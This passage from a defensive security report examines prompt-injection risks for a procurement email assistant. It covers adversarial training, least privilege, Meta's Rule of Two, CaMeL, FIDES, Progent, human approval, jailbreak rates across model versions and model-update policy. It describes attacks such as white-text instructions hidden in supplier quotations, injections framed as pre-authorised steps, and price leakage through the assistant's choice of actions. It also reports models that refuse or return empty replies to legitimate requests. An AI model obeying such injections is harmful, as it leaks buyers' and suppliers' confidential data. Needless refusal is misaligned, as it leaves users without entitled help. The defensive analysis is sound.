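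| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. Two of those differences are only one or two tasks, and the third, 19 against 11, falls just short of the usual 5% significance level if the results are treated as separate samples. The study is therefore weak evidence that a larger collection weakens the defence, and somewhat better evidence that size alone doesn't improve it.

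The researchers think both tools kept reusing a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. The tools do reward variety, but they measure it by wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing. PIPETTE sorts successful attacks by technique and pays its attacker an extra reward of

r = s × (1 − E)

where s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E runs from 0 to 1 according to how fully the techniques already collected explain the new attack. A reworded old trick has an E close to 1 and earns almost nothing. PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three on both models and gave the strongest defence in every set-up, which fits the view that variety matters more than size. The collections also differed in other ways, so the study doesn't prove it.

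Adversarial training can also make a model less useful. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama model completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2%. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but its usual reward doesn't distinguish between two mistakes: it is zero both when the agent obeys the attacker and when it gives up on the user's task. PIPETTE adds a reward for each token, based on whether the model is more likely to produce that token when told to ignore the injection or when told to follow it. With this addition, both small models completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before training, and Qwen3-4B took at most 0.6 seconds longer per task.

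An attacker model that had about 250 tries at each of the 40 tasks succeeded on between 0% and 10% of the tasks against the three PIPETTE-trained models tested this way. But the attacker had only 4 billion weights. In the DeepMind tests, a stronger attacker broke models that a weaker one couldn't, so these rates could also rise with a stronger attacker.

### Whether CoER's attackers resemble outsiders

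In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report one of the steepest falls in attack success, from 41.3% to 0.2%, while the share of tasks completed safely rose from 39.6% to 76.2%. They trained an attacker and a defender against each other, keeping earlier versions of both so that neither lost what it had already learned. They then ran the attackers against two stronger models and trained the defender to imitate the runs in which those models stayed safe and finished the task.

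The attackers in that test had the same base model as the defender, Qwen3.5-9B. On a separate benchmark, AgentLAB, the researchers used GPT-5.4 as the attacker, and the success rate fell only from 37.4% to 14.1%. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks, so the two final rates aren't directly comparable. The last training stage cut the success rate of the researchers' own attackers from 25.8% to 0.2%, but GPT-5.4's only from 15.8% to 14.1%, so most of that stage's benefit apparently applied to attackers like the ones in training. However, it also helped on InjecAgent, a separate set of prewritten attacks, where the success rate on the harder version fell from 17.4% to 2.0%.

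Unlike CoER's attackers, a real supplier couldn't watch the assistant's tool calls and revise the injection halfway through a task. But the supplier could use a much stronger model than Qwen3.5-9B, so 14.1% is a more cautious planning figure than 0.2%.

### When a lower success rate is enough

Developers can fairly point out that cutting attack success from 40% to below 1% prevents most attacks. Critics reply that an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. CoER's results support both points. When Zhang and colleagues allowed attackers up to eight attempts at each case, the share of cases broken rose from 0.25% with a single attempt to 4.97%, about 20 times as high but still far below the undefended model's rate.

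Lowering the success rate of injections matters most when attacks are untargeted and a success does little harm. If the assistant sorts incoming mail and drafts replies for a buyer to read, a hijacked draft wastes a few minutes. With five injections a day, a success rate of 40% means two hijacked drafts a day, and 0.5% means one every 40 days. Adding a filter that stops 95% of injections would extend that to one every 800 days if the filter and the model failed independently. They probably don't, because an injection written like ordinary business correspondence is more likely to get past both, so the true interval is probably between 40 and 800 days.

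The critics are right that lowering the success rate of injection isn't enough when a determined attacker wants something the company can't take back. A supplier trying to steal a competitor's contract prices has to succeed only once, and can practise on a copy of the assistant first. Filters and training make the theft slower and more expensive, but they don't justify giving the assistant both the contract store and an unrestricted email tool, or letting it make unrestricted payments.

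Biased advice is harder to classify, and restricting the assistant's permissions won't stop it. Filters and training are therefore the main technical defences, though they are imperfect. For a large order, a buyer should read the competing quotations before acting on the assistant's ranking.

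## Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

Some injections will get past every filter, and some of those will hijack the model. The damage then depends on what the assistant can do, which the company can limit with ordinary software outside the model. For example, that software can apply the same rule to every outgoing email, no matter how convincing the text that prompted it was.

### Permissions, accounts and exits

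The simplest limit is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its current task needs. Assistants often violate it by running with an employee's full permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it may do there. When a buyer asks about one supplier's delivery terms, the software could give the assistant a credential that opens only that supplier's contracts. An injected request for a competitor's prices would then fail.

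Removing unneeded tools also helps, up to a point. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, ran AgentDojo's attacks against an agent built on GPT-4o. With no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. When the model had to choose its tools before reading any outside text and could use no others afterwards, 20 succeeded. This restriction doesn't help when the attacker wants a tool that the task also needs. For example, if a buyer asks the assistant to answer a supplier, the assistant keeps its email tool, and an attacker needs only that tool to steal data.

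The same idea applies to whole jobs, which can run under separate accounts. The job that sorts incoming mail doesn't need the contract store, so its account can be denied access to that store. Each job also needs its own memory notes, because shared notes would carry an injected instruction from the mail-sorting job to one with access to prices.

Outbound controls limit where a hijacked assistant can send data. The chat window can block images and show outside links as plain text. A list of permitted sites is weaker, since EchoLeak's stolen data left through a Microsoft service on such a list. A list of permitted email recipients stops the assistant from writing to a stranger, but a supplier who hides an instruction in a quotation is already on the list. To prevent that kind of leak, the company has to control what the email says or have a person send it.

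If the assistant runs code, for instance to open an attachment, the code should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access or company credentials. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) recommend a sandbox for an agent that analyses databases in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, and judge that the agent loses no useful function. The agent can still leak data through the charts and answers it produces, so a sandbox doesn't replace the other limits.

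### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" of untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out covers only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers attacks that need no private data, such as deleting files or placing an order. Its example is an email assistant that reads messages from anyone, searches the existing inbox and sends replies, much like the procurement assistant.

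As reposted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the rule allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. Meta presents this as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. An agent that needs all three must have human approval, according to Samsen Knowledge's notes on the rule, also titled *Agents Rule of Two*.

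The procurement assistant has all three, so the company would have to split it. One version could read suppliers' emails and contracts but show its answers only to buyers. Another could read suppliers' emails and send acknowledgements without access to contracts. A third version, with private data and outside email but no untrusted text, is hardly possible for a purchasing department, because suppliers' lawyers drafted some of the clauses in its contracts.

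Meta's diagram labels any combination of two properties "safe", which overstates the protection. The first version can still give a buyer a false answer, and the second can still send an email that appears to accept a supplier's terms. The limit also covers only a single session, and a memory note can carry an injection into a later one. The software therefore has to treat notes drawn from outside text as outside text.

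### Six ways to build a restricted agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable security guarantees. They propose narrower agents, designed so that untrusted text can't trigger a consequential action once the agent has read it. Their six design patterns differ in how much information the agent may take from that text.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do | What the pattern rules out |
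|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it sits in the data those actions return | Any answer that requires reading a document |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of an email already in the plan | Choosing the next step from what a document says |
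| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a number or a yes or no | Falsify the result for its own document | Work that requires reading several documents together |
| Dual LLM | A planning model handles outside text only as named variables, while a second model without tools reads it | Corrupt the text held in a variable | Plans that depend on the planner reading that text |
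| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a whole program in advance | Corrupt values that the program uses | Tasks too open-ended to write as a program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Act through the retrieved data, if they contain an injection | Answers that depend on details of the original wording |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that fixing an email and calendar assistant's plan in advance would have few drawbacks, because outside text should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. Costa and colleagues' classification of AgentDojo's tasks supports this. Only 5% of tasks in the office setting required the agent to choose its actions based on what it read, compared with 43.8% in the banking setting and 42.9% in the Slack setting.

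Map-reduce is particularly useful for comparing quotations. A separate model call reads each one and returns the price and delivery time, and ordinary code ranks them. A supplier who hides "recommend us first" in a quotation can then only falsify its own figures, which a buyer can check against the document before ordering. But the company loses the assistant's judgement on anything that doesn't fit in the chosen fields, such as a vague warranty.

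### One quotation through CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and other researchers introduced CaMeL in 2025. It combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns with a record of where each value came from. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, CaMeL has a planning model that writes a program, a quarantined model without tools that reads untrusted text, and an interpreter that runs the program and checks each tool call against the operator's policies.

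Suppose a buyer types, "Check whether supplier A's new quotation changes the delivery time in our contract, and if so, email them to confirm it." The contract gives 30 days and the quotation gives 60. White text in the quotation tells the assistant to include supplier B's contract prices in its reply. The planning model sees only the buyer's request and the descriptions of the tools, from which it writes a program with these steps:

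1. Fetch supplier A's latest quotation.
2. Fetch supplier A's contract.
3. Have the quarantined model extract the delivery time from each document, as a whole number of days.
4. If the numbers differ, email the address for supplier A in the company's directory and ask for confirmation of the new number.
5. Show the buyer both numbers.

The interpreter runs the first step and attaches two tags to the quotation. One gives its source, an email from supplier A, and the other lists who may read it, the company and supplier A. The contract gets similar tags. The quarantined model then reads the quotation, including the white text. It may well follow the instructions in that text, but it has no tools, and the program accepts only a number from it. The model returns 60, which the interpreter stores with the quotation's tags.

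The numbers differ, so the program moves on to the step that sends the email. Before sending it, the interpreter passes the recipient, the message and their tags to a policy, a short function that the company wrote in advance. The policy checks that the address came from the directory and that supplier A may read everything in the message. Both conditions hold, so the email goes out. The program has no step that fetches supplier B's prices, and the white text could not add one.

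The tags matter more when the task itself needs both suppliers' data. If the buyer asks for a comparison of the two contracts and a reply to supplier A, the quarantined model reads supplier B's prices and could copy them into the reply. A value derived from both documents keeps only the readers they share:

{company, A} ∩ {company, B} = {company}

Supplier A isn't in that set, so the policy blocks the email. It would also block a harmless reply drafted from both contracts, because the interpreter can't trace which facts the quarantined model used.

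### What CaMeL costs

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that in CaMeL's main result on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3 model, it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded.

Other researchers' tests of CaMeL found similar security but larger losses of utility. In their AttriGuard tests, He and colleagues measured an attack success rate of zero, a drop of about 20% in utility and about five times the token use. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the median AgentDojo task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. *CapLite* (2026), a proposal for protecting agents that run on small models, reports that across 15 models CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks (0.14%) and used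 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports how defences performed on newly generated test cases. CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, a filter, completed 90% and let through 7.5% of attacks. All the published percentages are multiples of 2.5, so there were probably about 40 cases, and CaMeL's rate would represent one successful attack.

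The difference between 77% and 27.5% probably reflects both the models and the tasks. The planning model has to write correct code for data it hasn't seen, which is hard for a weak model and impossible for some requests. It also needs to know the format of each tool's results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit these formats, so testers had to add them before CaMeL worked reasonably well. The procurement company would have to document the formats for its own tools, but only once.

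### FIDES and Progent

FIDES, developed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. It labels all data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. The strictest policy allows a consequential tool call only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to make it, and allows data to go only to its listed readers.

If the planning model read a quotation directly, it would lose the email tool for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in variables, as CaMeL does, and lets the planner ask a quarantined model narrow questions about it. The software can restrict the answer to yes or no. An attacker could then control only one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction, so the operator may let the planner see the answer. This allows requests such as "if this email proposes a meeting, add it to my calendar".

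Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks with the policies switched on. Averaged equally over AgentDojo's four settings, an ordinary GPT-4o agent completed 84% of tasks without the policies and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. With the o1 reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 percentage points to 16. Many of FIDES's failures were refusals by design, especially in banking, where users often ask the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it. The procurement assistant would likewise refuse to order whatever an emailed list requested.

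The security result depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company facing unknown attackers can't label data this way. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. The count of zero also leaves out some cases that AgentDojo scored as successes, including messages that the policy allowed and attacks that only altered text.

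Progent is easier to add to an existing assistant because it only checks tool calls. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model read the user's request, before any outside text arrives, and write rules for that task. A rule might allow contract searches only where the supplier is A. Software blocks any call that no rule allows. As the task proceeds, the language model may propose new rules, and a solver, a program that checks logical statements, compares them with the old ones. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

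A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so the agent's powers can shrink freely but can grow only with approval. Suppose white text in a quotation persuades the language model to propose a rule allowing emails to an outside address. The solver finds that the new rules allow a call that the old ones didn't, and holds them for approval. The company can also write permanent rules that no task's rules can override.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test approved every expansion automatically. Most of that reduction came from the initial rules, which cut it to 2.5% without any updates. Shi and colleagues report little loss of utility. In *CapLite*'s comparison, Progent completed 40.6% of tasks under attack, nearly 12 points more than CapLite and the highest figure reported there for any enforcement system. However, it let through 676 attacks, compared with 20 for CaMeL.

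### Attacks that obey the rules

Progent doesn't track where the data in a permitted call came from. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a rule fixes the recipient of a message but leaves its body unrestricted. If a buyer asks the assistant to reply to supplier A, a similar rule would let an injected instruction put supplier B's prices in the reply. Restricting contract searches to supplier A would prevent this, but in the AgentDojo test Shi and colleagues allowed the ordinary read-only tools for every task. A company that copied that setting would let the assistant search every supplier's contracts.

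A badly written rule can also let an attack through, even if the check enforces it perfectly. For example, if a rule allows any address ending with a supplier's domain name, an attacker could register a longer domain with the same ending. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes writing such policies by hand as error-prone, and notes that injected text may cause Progent's updates to loosen them. Requiring approval for updates prevents this loosening only if the approver refuses the harmful ones.

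None of these systems guarantees a truthful answer. CaMeL's quarantined model could report 30 days when the quotation gives 60, and the buyer would see no change in the terms. Under FIDES, an email could make the assistant produce an empty summary. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that make an agent favour one valid option over another, and removed two such attacks, both about choosing hotels, from their tests. They argue that an attacker who controls the source could change the facts in it instead. This argument is less convincing when the attacker is a supplier, who may have to honour a false price but not a hidden request for a recommendation.

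Information can also leak through the assistant's choice of actions. Suppose a buyer has told the assistant to email supplier A whenever its quotation is higher than supplier B's. Supplier A can then learn which price is higher from whether it receives an email. If it knows that supplier B's price is between €1 and €1,000, it can find that price to the nearest euro with about ten quotations, because each one halves the range and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This works even though every email complies with a rule against disclosing prices. FIDES's formal guarantee covers direct flows of data but not this kind of inference, and Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two similar leaks in their own system.

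Users can also undermine the labels. All three systems treat the user's request as trusted, so if a buyer pastes a paragraph from a supplier's email into the chat, the systems trust the supplier's words as if the buyer had written them.

### The adaptive test of June 2026

Most of the security figures for these systems come from fixed attacks. Twelve earlier defences passed tests of this kind before Nasr and colleagues broke most of those defences. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues proposed a protocol for testing enforcement systems against attackers who know the defence, and ran a first version of it on Progent. Their agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also wrote Progent's rules. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings and repeated the study three times.

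Their adaptive attack described the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised. It was meant to make the language model that updates the rules permit the action.

| AgentDojo setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office suite | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
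| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent remained effective under the adaptive attack, but the difference between the last two columns comes from very few cases. Eight user tasks give 72 banking cases and 40 Slack cases. The adaptive attack therefore raised the average number of successes per run from about one to about three in banking, and lowered it from about four to about two in Slack. The office suite does not help with this comparison because the agent ignored the injections there even without a defence.

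The attack was also weak. Narisetty and colleagues wrote one template with Progent in mind and did not revise it after each failure. They suspect that its milder wording made the agent itself less likely to obey, which would explain the lower rate in Slack. They did not test mathematically optimised attacks or attacks that use only tools the rules already allow. Progent leaves room for the second kind because it does not restrict the body of a message. They work for LaunchSafe, a company building security tools on the same principle, and the study has not been peer reviewed.

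The result agrees with other evidence. Shi and colleagues' own adaptive attacks, one of them automated, raised the attack success rate against Progent only slightly, and Progent also withstood the adaptive attacker that Ma and colleagues built. This evidence reasonably supports the view that a fixed check on actions is harder to beat than a filter. It is much weaker evidence about CaMeL and FIDES, which the June test did not include.

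Progent cut the share of completed tasks by two-fifths and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues saw little loss with GPT-4o, so the small model probably wrote poor rules. A company that wants to save money by using a small model to write the rules should first measure how many tasks the assistant still completes.

### Human approval

Asking a buyer to approve each risky action seems to solve many of these problems, because the buyer knows what the request was for, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. Costa and colleagues make the same point about "confirmation fatigue". Both treat this as a known hazard and do not measure it.

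The procurement assistant's numbers show why it is plausible. With one hijack about every 40 days and 2,000 outgoing emails a day, buyers would approve about 80,000 legitimate emails for each malicious one. At half a minute per email, this would take nearly 17 hours a day. If the software asked about only 40 or so unusual emails a day, approval would take 20 minutes, but a buyer would still see about 1,600 harmless requests for each attack, assuming that the software flagged the malicious email.

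Progent reduces how often people are asked for approval by requiring it only for rule changes that expand the agent's powers, which were 6% of the changes it proposed on AgentDojo. With manual approval, attack success fell to zero. However, Shi and colleagues assumed a security-conscious approver who would never grant unrestricted payments or accept a malicious address. The result therefore shows what careful decisions could achieve, but not how often busy employees would make them.

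A careful approver can also miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an email that carries stolen data in invisible characters. They also warn against exempting messages to coworkers from approval, since a hijacked assistant could ask a coworker to approve a dangerous action or ignore an alert. The approver needs to see facts that the attacker can't rewrite, such as the actual recipient and the source of each value. An approver can judge an email much more easily with the warning "This email to supplier A contains a figure from supplier B's contract" than from the draft alone. Producing that warning requires the kind of tracking that CaMeL and FIDES do.

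### Changes to the procurement assistant

The company should start with the changes that give the most protection for the least loss of function. The following order assumes that it most fears the theft of contract prices.

| Rank | Change | What it prevents | Function lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block images and show outside links as plain text | Theft through the chat window, or 40 of the 60 paths on the exposure map | Image previews and one-click access to suppliers' sites |
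| 2 | Limit each session to one supplier's contracts, emails and notes | An injection from one supplier reaching another's prices | Comparing suppliers in an ordinary session |
| 3 | Send only fixed templates automatically, to addresses in the company's directory, and leave other emails as drafts for buyers | Free-form leaks and unauthorised commitments | Immediate replies to unusual questions |
| 4 | Compare quotations in a separate job that extracts set fields, ranks them with code and can't send email | Hidden requests for a better ranking, and leaks of one bid to another bidder | Judgements on terms outside the set fields, and comparing and replying in one request |
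| 5 | Save memory notes only when a buyer confirms them, and record their source | Most instructions that would persist into later sessions | Automatic learning from suppliers' emails |
| 6 | Run frequent multi-step tasks through a CaMeL-style planner | Outside text adding or redirecting actions | Open-ended requests such as "deal with whatever they need", at roughly three to five times the token cost |

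The third change is still necessary after the second. A session limited to supplier A can still access the notes on supplier A, which may include the highest price the company would pay for that supplier's goods. The templates should have room only for items such as an order number and a delivery date, and code should check each item against the company's records before the email goes out.

Buyers will probably object most to the third change, because they will have to handle some of their correspondence themselves again. If a tenth of the 2,000 daily emails don't fit a template, buyers will have 200 drafts a day to read and send. The company can reduce that number by adding templates for common questions, which is safer than letting the assistant send free-form replies to trusted suppliers.

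## Deciding whether to accept a model update

Email templates, permission checks and outbound controls work the same way whichever model is running, but test results may not hold for a new version because they describe one version of the model working with one set of prompts. When a new version appears, the company has to decide whether to accept it, which it can do only if it is able to refuse.

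### Pinning as a policy

Calling the model by a dated name lets the company refuse a new version for a while, unless something else overrides that choice. On Microsoft's cloud, for example, a standard deployment of an OpenAI model has an upgrade setting with three options. Microsoft can switch the deployment when a new default version appears, switch it only when the old version retires, or never switch it, in which case the deployment stops working on the retirement date. The third option is the safest for the procurement assistant, because buyers can read quotations themselves for a day or two, whereas an untested model would keep sending emails.

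A pinned model name can also cover more than one model. When the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flag a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, may answer it instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened partway through tasks on one agent benchmark, and that the only record of the switch was a separate log event. The safeguards had flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity, so a manufacturer that buys chemicals could plausibly trigger them. A company that pins such a model should log which model produced each answer and test both models.

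### Contracts, test categories and gates

Chishti and colleagues propose a framework for companies that depend on a hosted model. The company first writes a "production contract", a list of measurable things the system must do. It then groups its test requests by the kind of harm a failure would cause and scores each group separately. A "compatibility gate" compares every score with the contract and holds the update for review if any group falls short. The company can then adapt the prompt, change the workflow or fall back to another model, and run the tests again.

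One example is an assistant that writes backend code. More than 95% of its database code must pass the tests, and the code must also pass some mandatory tests. All of its JSON (a structured text format that other programs read) must follow the formatting rules, and none of its code may fail the security checks.

The evidence for the framework is thin. Chishti and colleagues tested 25 prompts by hand on seven Claude models. Database and authentication code stayed fairly stable between versions, while structured output changed more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. This difference supports scoring the groups of prompts separately. But they didn't use a gate to accept or refuse an update in a working product, and they acknowledge choosing their thresholds by intuition. Nobody yet knows how many bad updates such a gate would stop,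 or how many good ones it would block.

If a model's replies are valid 99.5% of the time, the chance that 400 replies all pass is 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 13%. The 100% threshold would therefore reject even an unchanged model about seven times in eight. The company would do better to base most limits on the old version's results in the same tests, and set a limit of zero only for failures it couldn't accept even once.

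Tests can block a model update only if the company isn't already running the new version. If the company calls the model through an alias, the new version is live before the tests start, so they can only detect problems with it.

Badagi and colleagues recommend testing the new model with the existing prompts before revising them, because if the company changed both together, it couldn't tell which had caused a failure. They also recommend retesting old failures that a prompt edit had fixed, since the fix may not work on a new model. For example, if the procurement assistant's prompt includes an instruction to read 03/04 as 3 April, some of the test quotations should contain ambiguous dates like that.

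### Why an old security result doesn't cover a new version

A developer's newest model can be easier to attack than the one before. Franco (2026) found this in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence that covered Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, in order of release.

Each model received 7,826 harmful requests under two automated attacks. In the first, tree search, an attacker model wrote several versions of a request, kept the promising ones and revised them based on the replies. In the second, one-shot persuasion, the attacker model rewrote the request once without feedback, for example by invoking authority or a hypothetical situation. An attempt succeeded if at least four of five AI judges rated the reply harmful.

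| Share of attempts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Succeeded, tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Succeeded, one-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Received any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Succeeded, tree search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Succeeded, persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

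Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from not replying, since an empty reply can't be harmful. The security vendor Reco saw the same pattern in its own attack tests. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 earned nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned nothing 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. An empty reply may be safe, but it leaves a buyer in a purchasing department without an answer. Under persuasion, the gap between the models remains even when only the attempts they answered are counted.

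The size of the rise from 0.42% to 7.63% is doubtful because Franco used a newer attacker model for the Fable 5.1 round. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success of both attacks about equally. But one-shot persuasion depends on a single message, so a stronger attacker might improve it more than tree search, which can correct its mistakes. Franco also claims that the tree-search gap disappears among answered attempts, but the study's figures for those attempts are 9.7% and 12.1%. Rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the matter, but Franco hasn't done that. Franco defends the direction of the change but not its exact size, which seems right.

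The ranking also depends on how many judges must agree to count a success. Fable 5 is best under every rule, but if one or two judges were enough, Opus 4.8 would be worst instead of Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 did improve on Fable 5 against tree search on child-safety requests, where the success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

All of these attacks are jailbreaks, so they don't show how well a model resists instructions hidden in a quotation. Between these two versions, resistance to jailbreaks may even have fallen while resistance to hidden instructions rose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also covers Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights and looser safeguards. The card reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt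 injection.

There doesn't seem to be an independent, like-for-like comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on prompt injection. Anthropic has published comparable figures for some of its other models, from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

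Independent tests of other models also show uneven progress. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, attacks hidden in the agent's working environment succeeded 40.4 percentage points less often against Opus 4.8 than against Opus 4.6 on the same tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol remained much weaker against hidden attacks than against direct ones. In the INFUSE benchmark, 26.3% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5 and 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, but only 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano.

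A model can get worse in one update even if it improves over several. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared how often models write working code with how often that code is secure. In three model families, the gap between the two widened at the middle version and then narrowed, at least when the researchers drew 50 samples per task. A company that updates one version at a time could end up using that middle version.

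A developer's test result may not apply to the company's setting. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, and safeguards lowered it only to 57.1%. The procurement assistant neither writes code nor operates a graphical interface, so the company has to repeat its own attack test on each new version.

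### Staying on the old version or moving

The best reason to keep the old version is that the company knows its faults and has written prompts to work around them. A new version can have new faults even when it's more secure. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused legitimate requests more often in cyber-related coding tests.

An operator who stays on an old model version misses security improvements, such as those from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The old model's defences stay fixed while attackers get better tools. The provider will also eventually withdraw the old version.

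| Provider | Promised notice for a standard model | A recent case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |
| OpenAI | At least six months, unless safety or compliance requires less | GPT-4.1: notice on 14 October 2026, shutdown on 14 January 2027 |
| Microsoft, as of May 2026 | At least 60 days, with a retirement date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead | Two GPT-4o versions: retired on 31 March 2026, with automatic upgrades to GPT-5.1 |

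OpenAI gave three months' notice before retiring GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its policy reserves that period for specialised variants and image models. Its retirement page gives no reason. A complaint on OpenAI's community forum describes a shutdown "without required notice". Notice for preview models can be as short as two weeks.

Retirement dates also depend on who hosts the model. Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on its standard deployments more than nine months before OpenAI's shutdown date. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Amazon and Google set their own schedules for Claude models on their cloud services. Anthropic emails customers who use its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves.

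Sixty days is a short time to move carefully to a new model. Suppose the procurement company needs a week for its first tests, three weeks to adapt prompts and retest, and four weeks for a gradual release. That leaves only four days in which it could still return to the old version. Microsoft makes a replacement available for testing about 90 days before retirement, but not on every type of deployment. In eight regions, GPT-5.1 wasn't available on the regional standard type until the automatic upgrade.

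A company that fine-tunes its model has even less choice. OpenAI retires a fine-tuned model along with the model it was built on, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers can't start new self-serve fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI has also scheduled its evaluation service to close on 30 November 2026, which is a good reason for a company to keep its test set and past results on its own systems.

On balance, the company should pin its model but test each plausible replacement soon after release and switch when one passes, rather than wait for a retirement notice. Running the ordinary and attack tests on two versions takes about 20,000 runs, less than half of one day's load. Anthropic publishes a "not sooner than" retirement date for each active model, which for its recent models is a year after release, so the company can plan for that date from the start.

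### Side-by-side runs, staged release and rollback

After the fixed tests, the company can send copies of real requests to the new version while buyers still see only the old version's answers. The new version needs its own memory notes. It also needs a dummy email tool that records messages without sending them, so that suppliers don't get two replies. OpenAI recommends comparing cost and response time as well as the answers.

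The company should keep the same settings where possible, but some may no longer exist. Anthropic removed the temperature setting in its API version of 21 October 2026, which returns an error if a request includes that setting. Earlier API versions return the same error only when a request sets a non-default temperature for Claude 4.7 and later models or for Claude Mythos Preview. Software that sets a temperature may fail when the company changes its model or API version.

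If the new version passes, the company can give it 1% of live traffic, or about 500 items a day, then raise the share in stages. It should assign versions by supplier rather than by email, so that the same version handles all of a supplier's correspondence and notes. It also has to monitor outputs and tool calls as well as the error log, because a replacement can drop JSON fields or reorder tool calls without raising the error rate (news.baeke.info, 2026, summarising Microsoft's migration advice).

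Sending 1% of traffic to the new version is enough to detect common faults quickly. If unreadable replies rise from 0.5% to 1.25%, the company would expect about 44 in the first week instead of 17 or 18. Injections are too rare for the company to learn much about them from the same traffic. At the assumed five a day across all traffic, the new version would receive one every 20 days, and most would probably fail. The company therefore has to finish its attack tests before the staged release begins.

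It should also decide in advance what would make it switch back to the old model, such as any disclosure of another supplier's prices, and who can order the switch without a meeting. The old model, its prompts and its filter settings have to stay ready. Switching back doesn't remove memory notes that the new version wrote, so the software should label each note with the version that wrote it and let an engineer withdraw those notes as a group. Emails that have already gone out can't be recalled, which is another reason to start with a small share.

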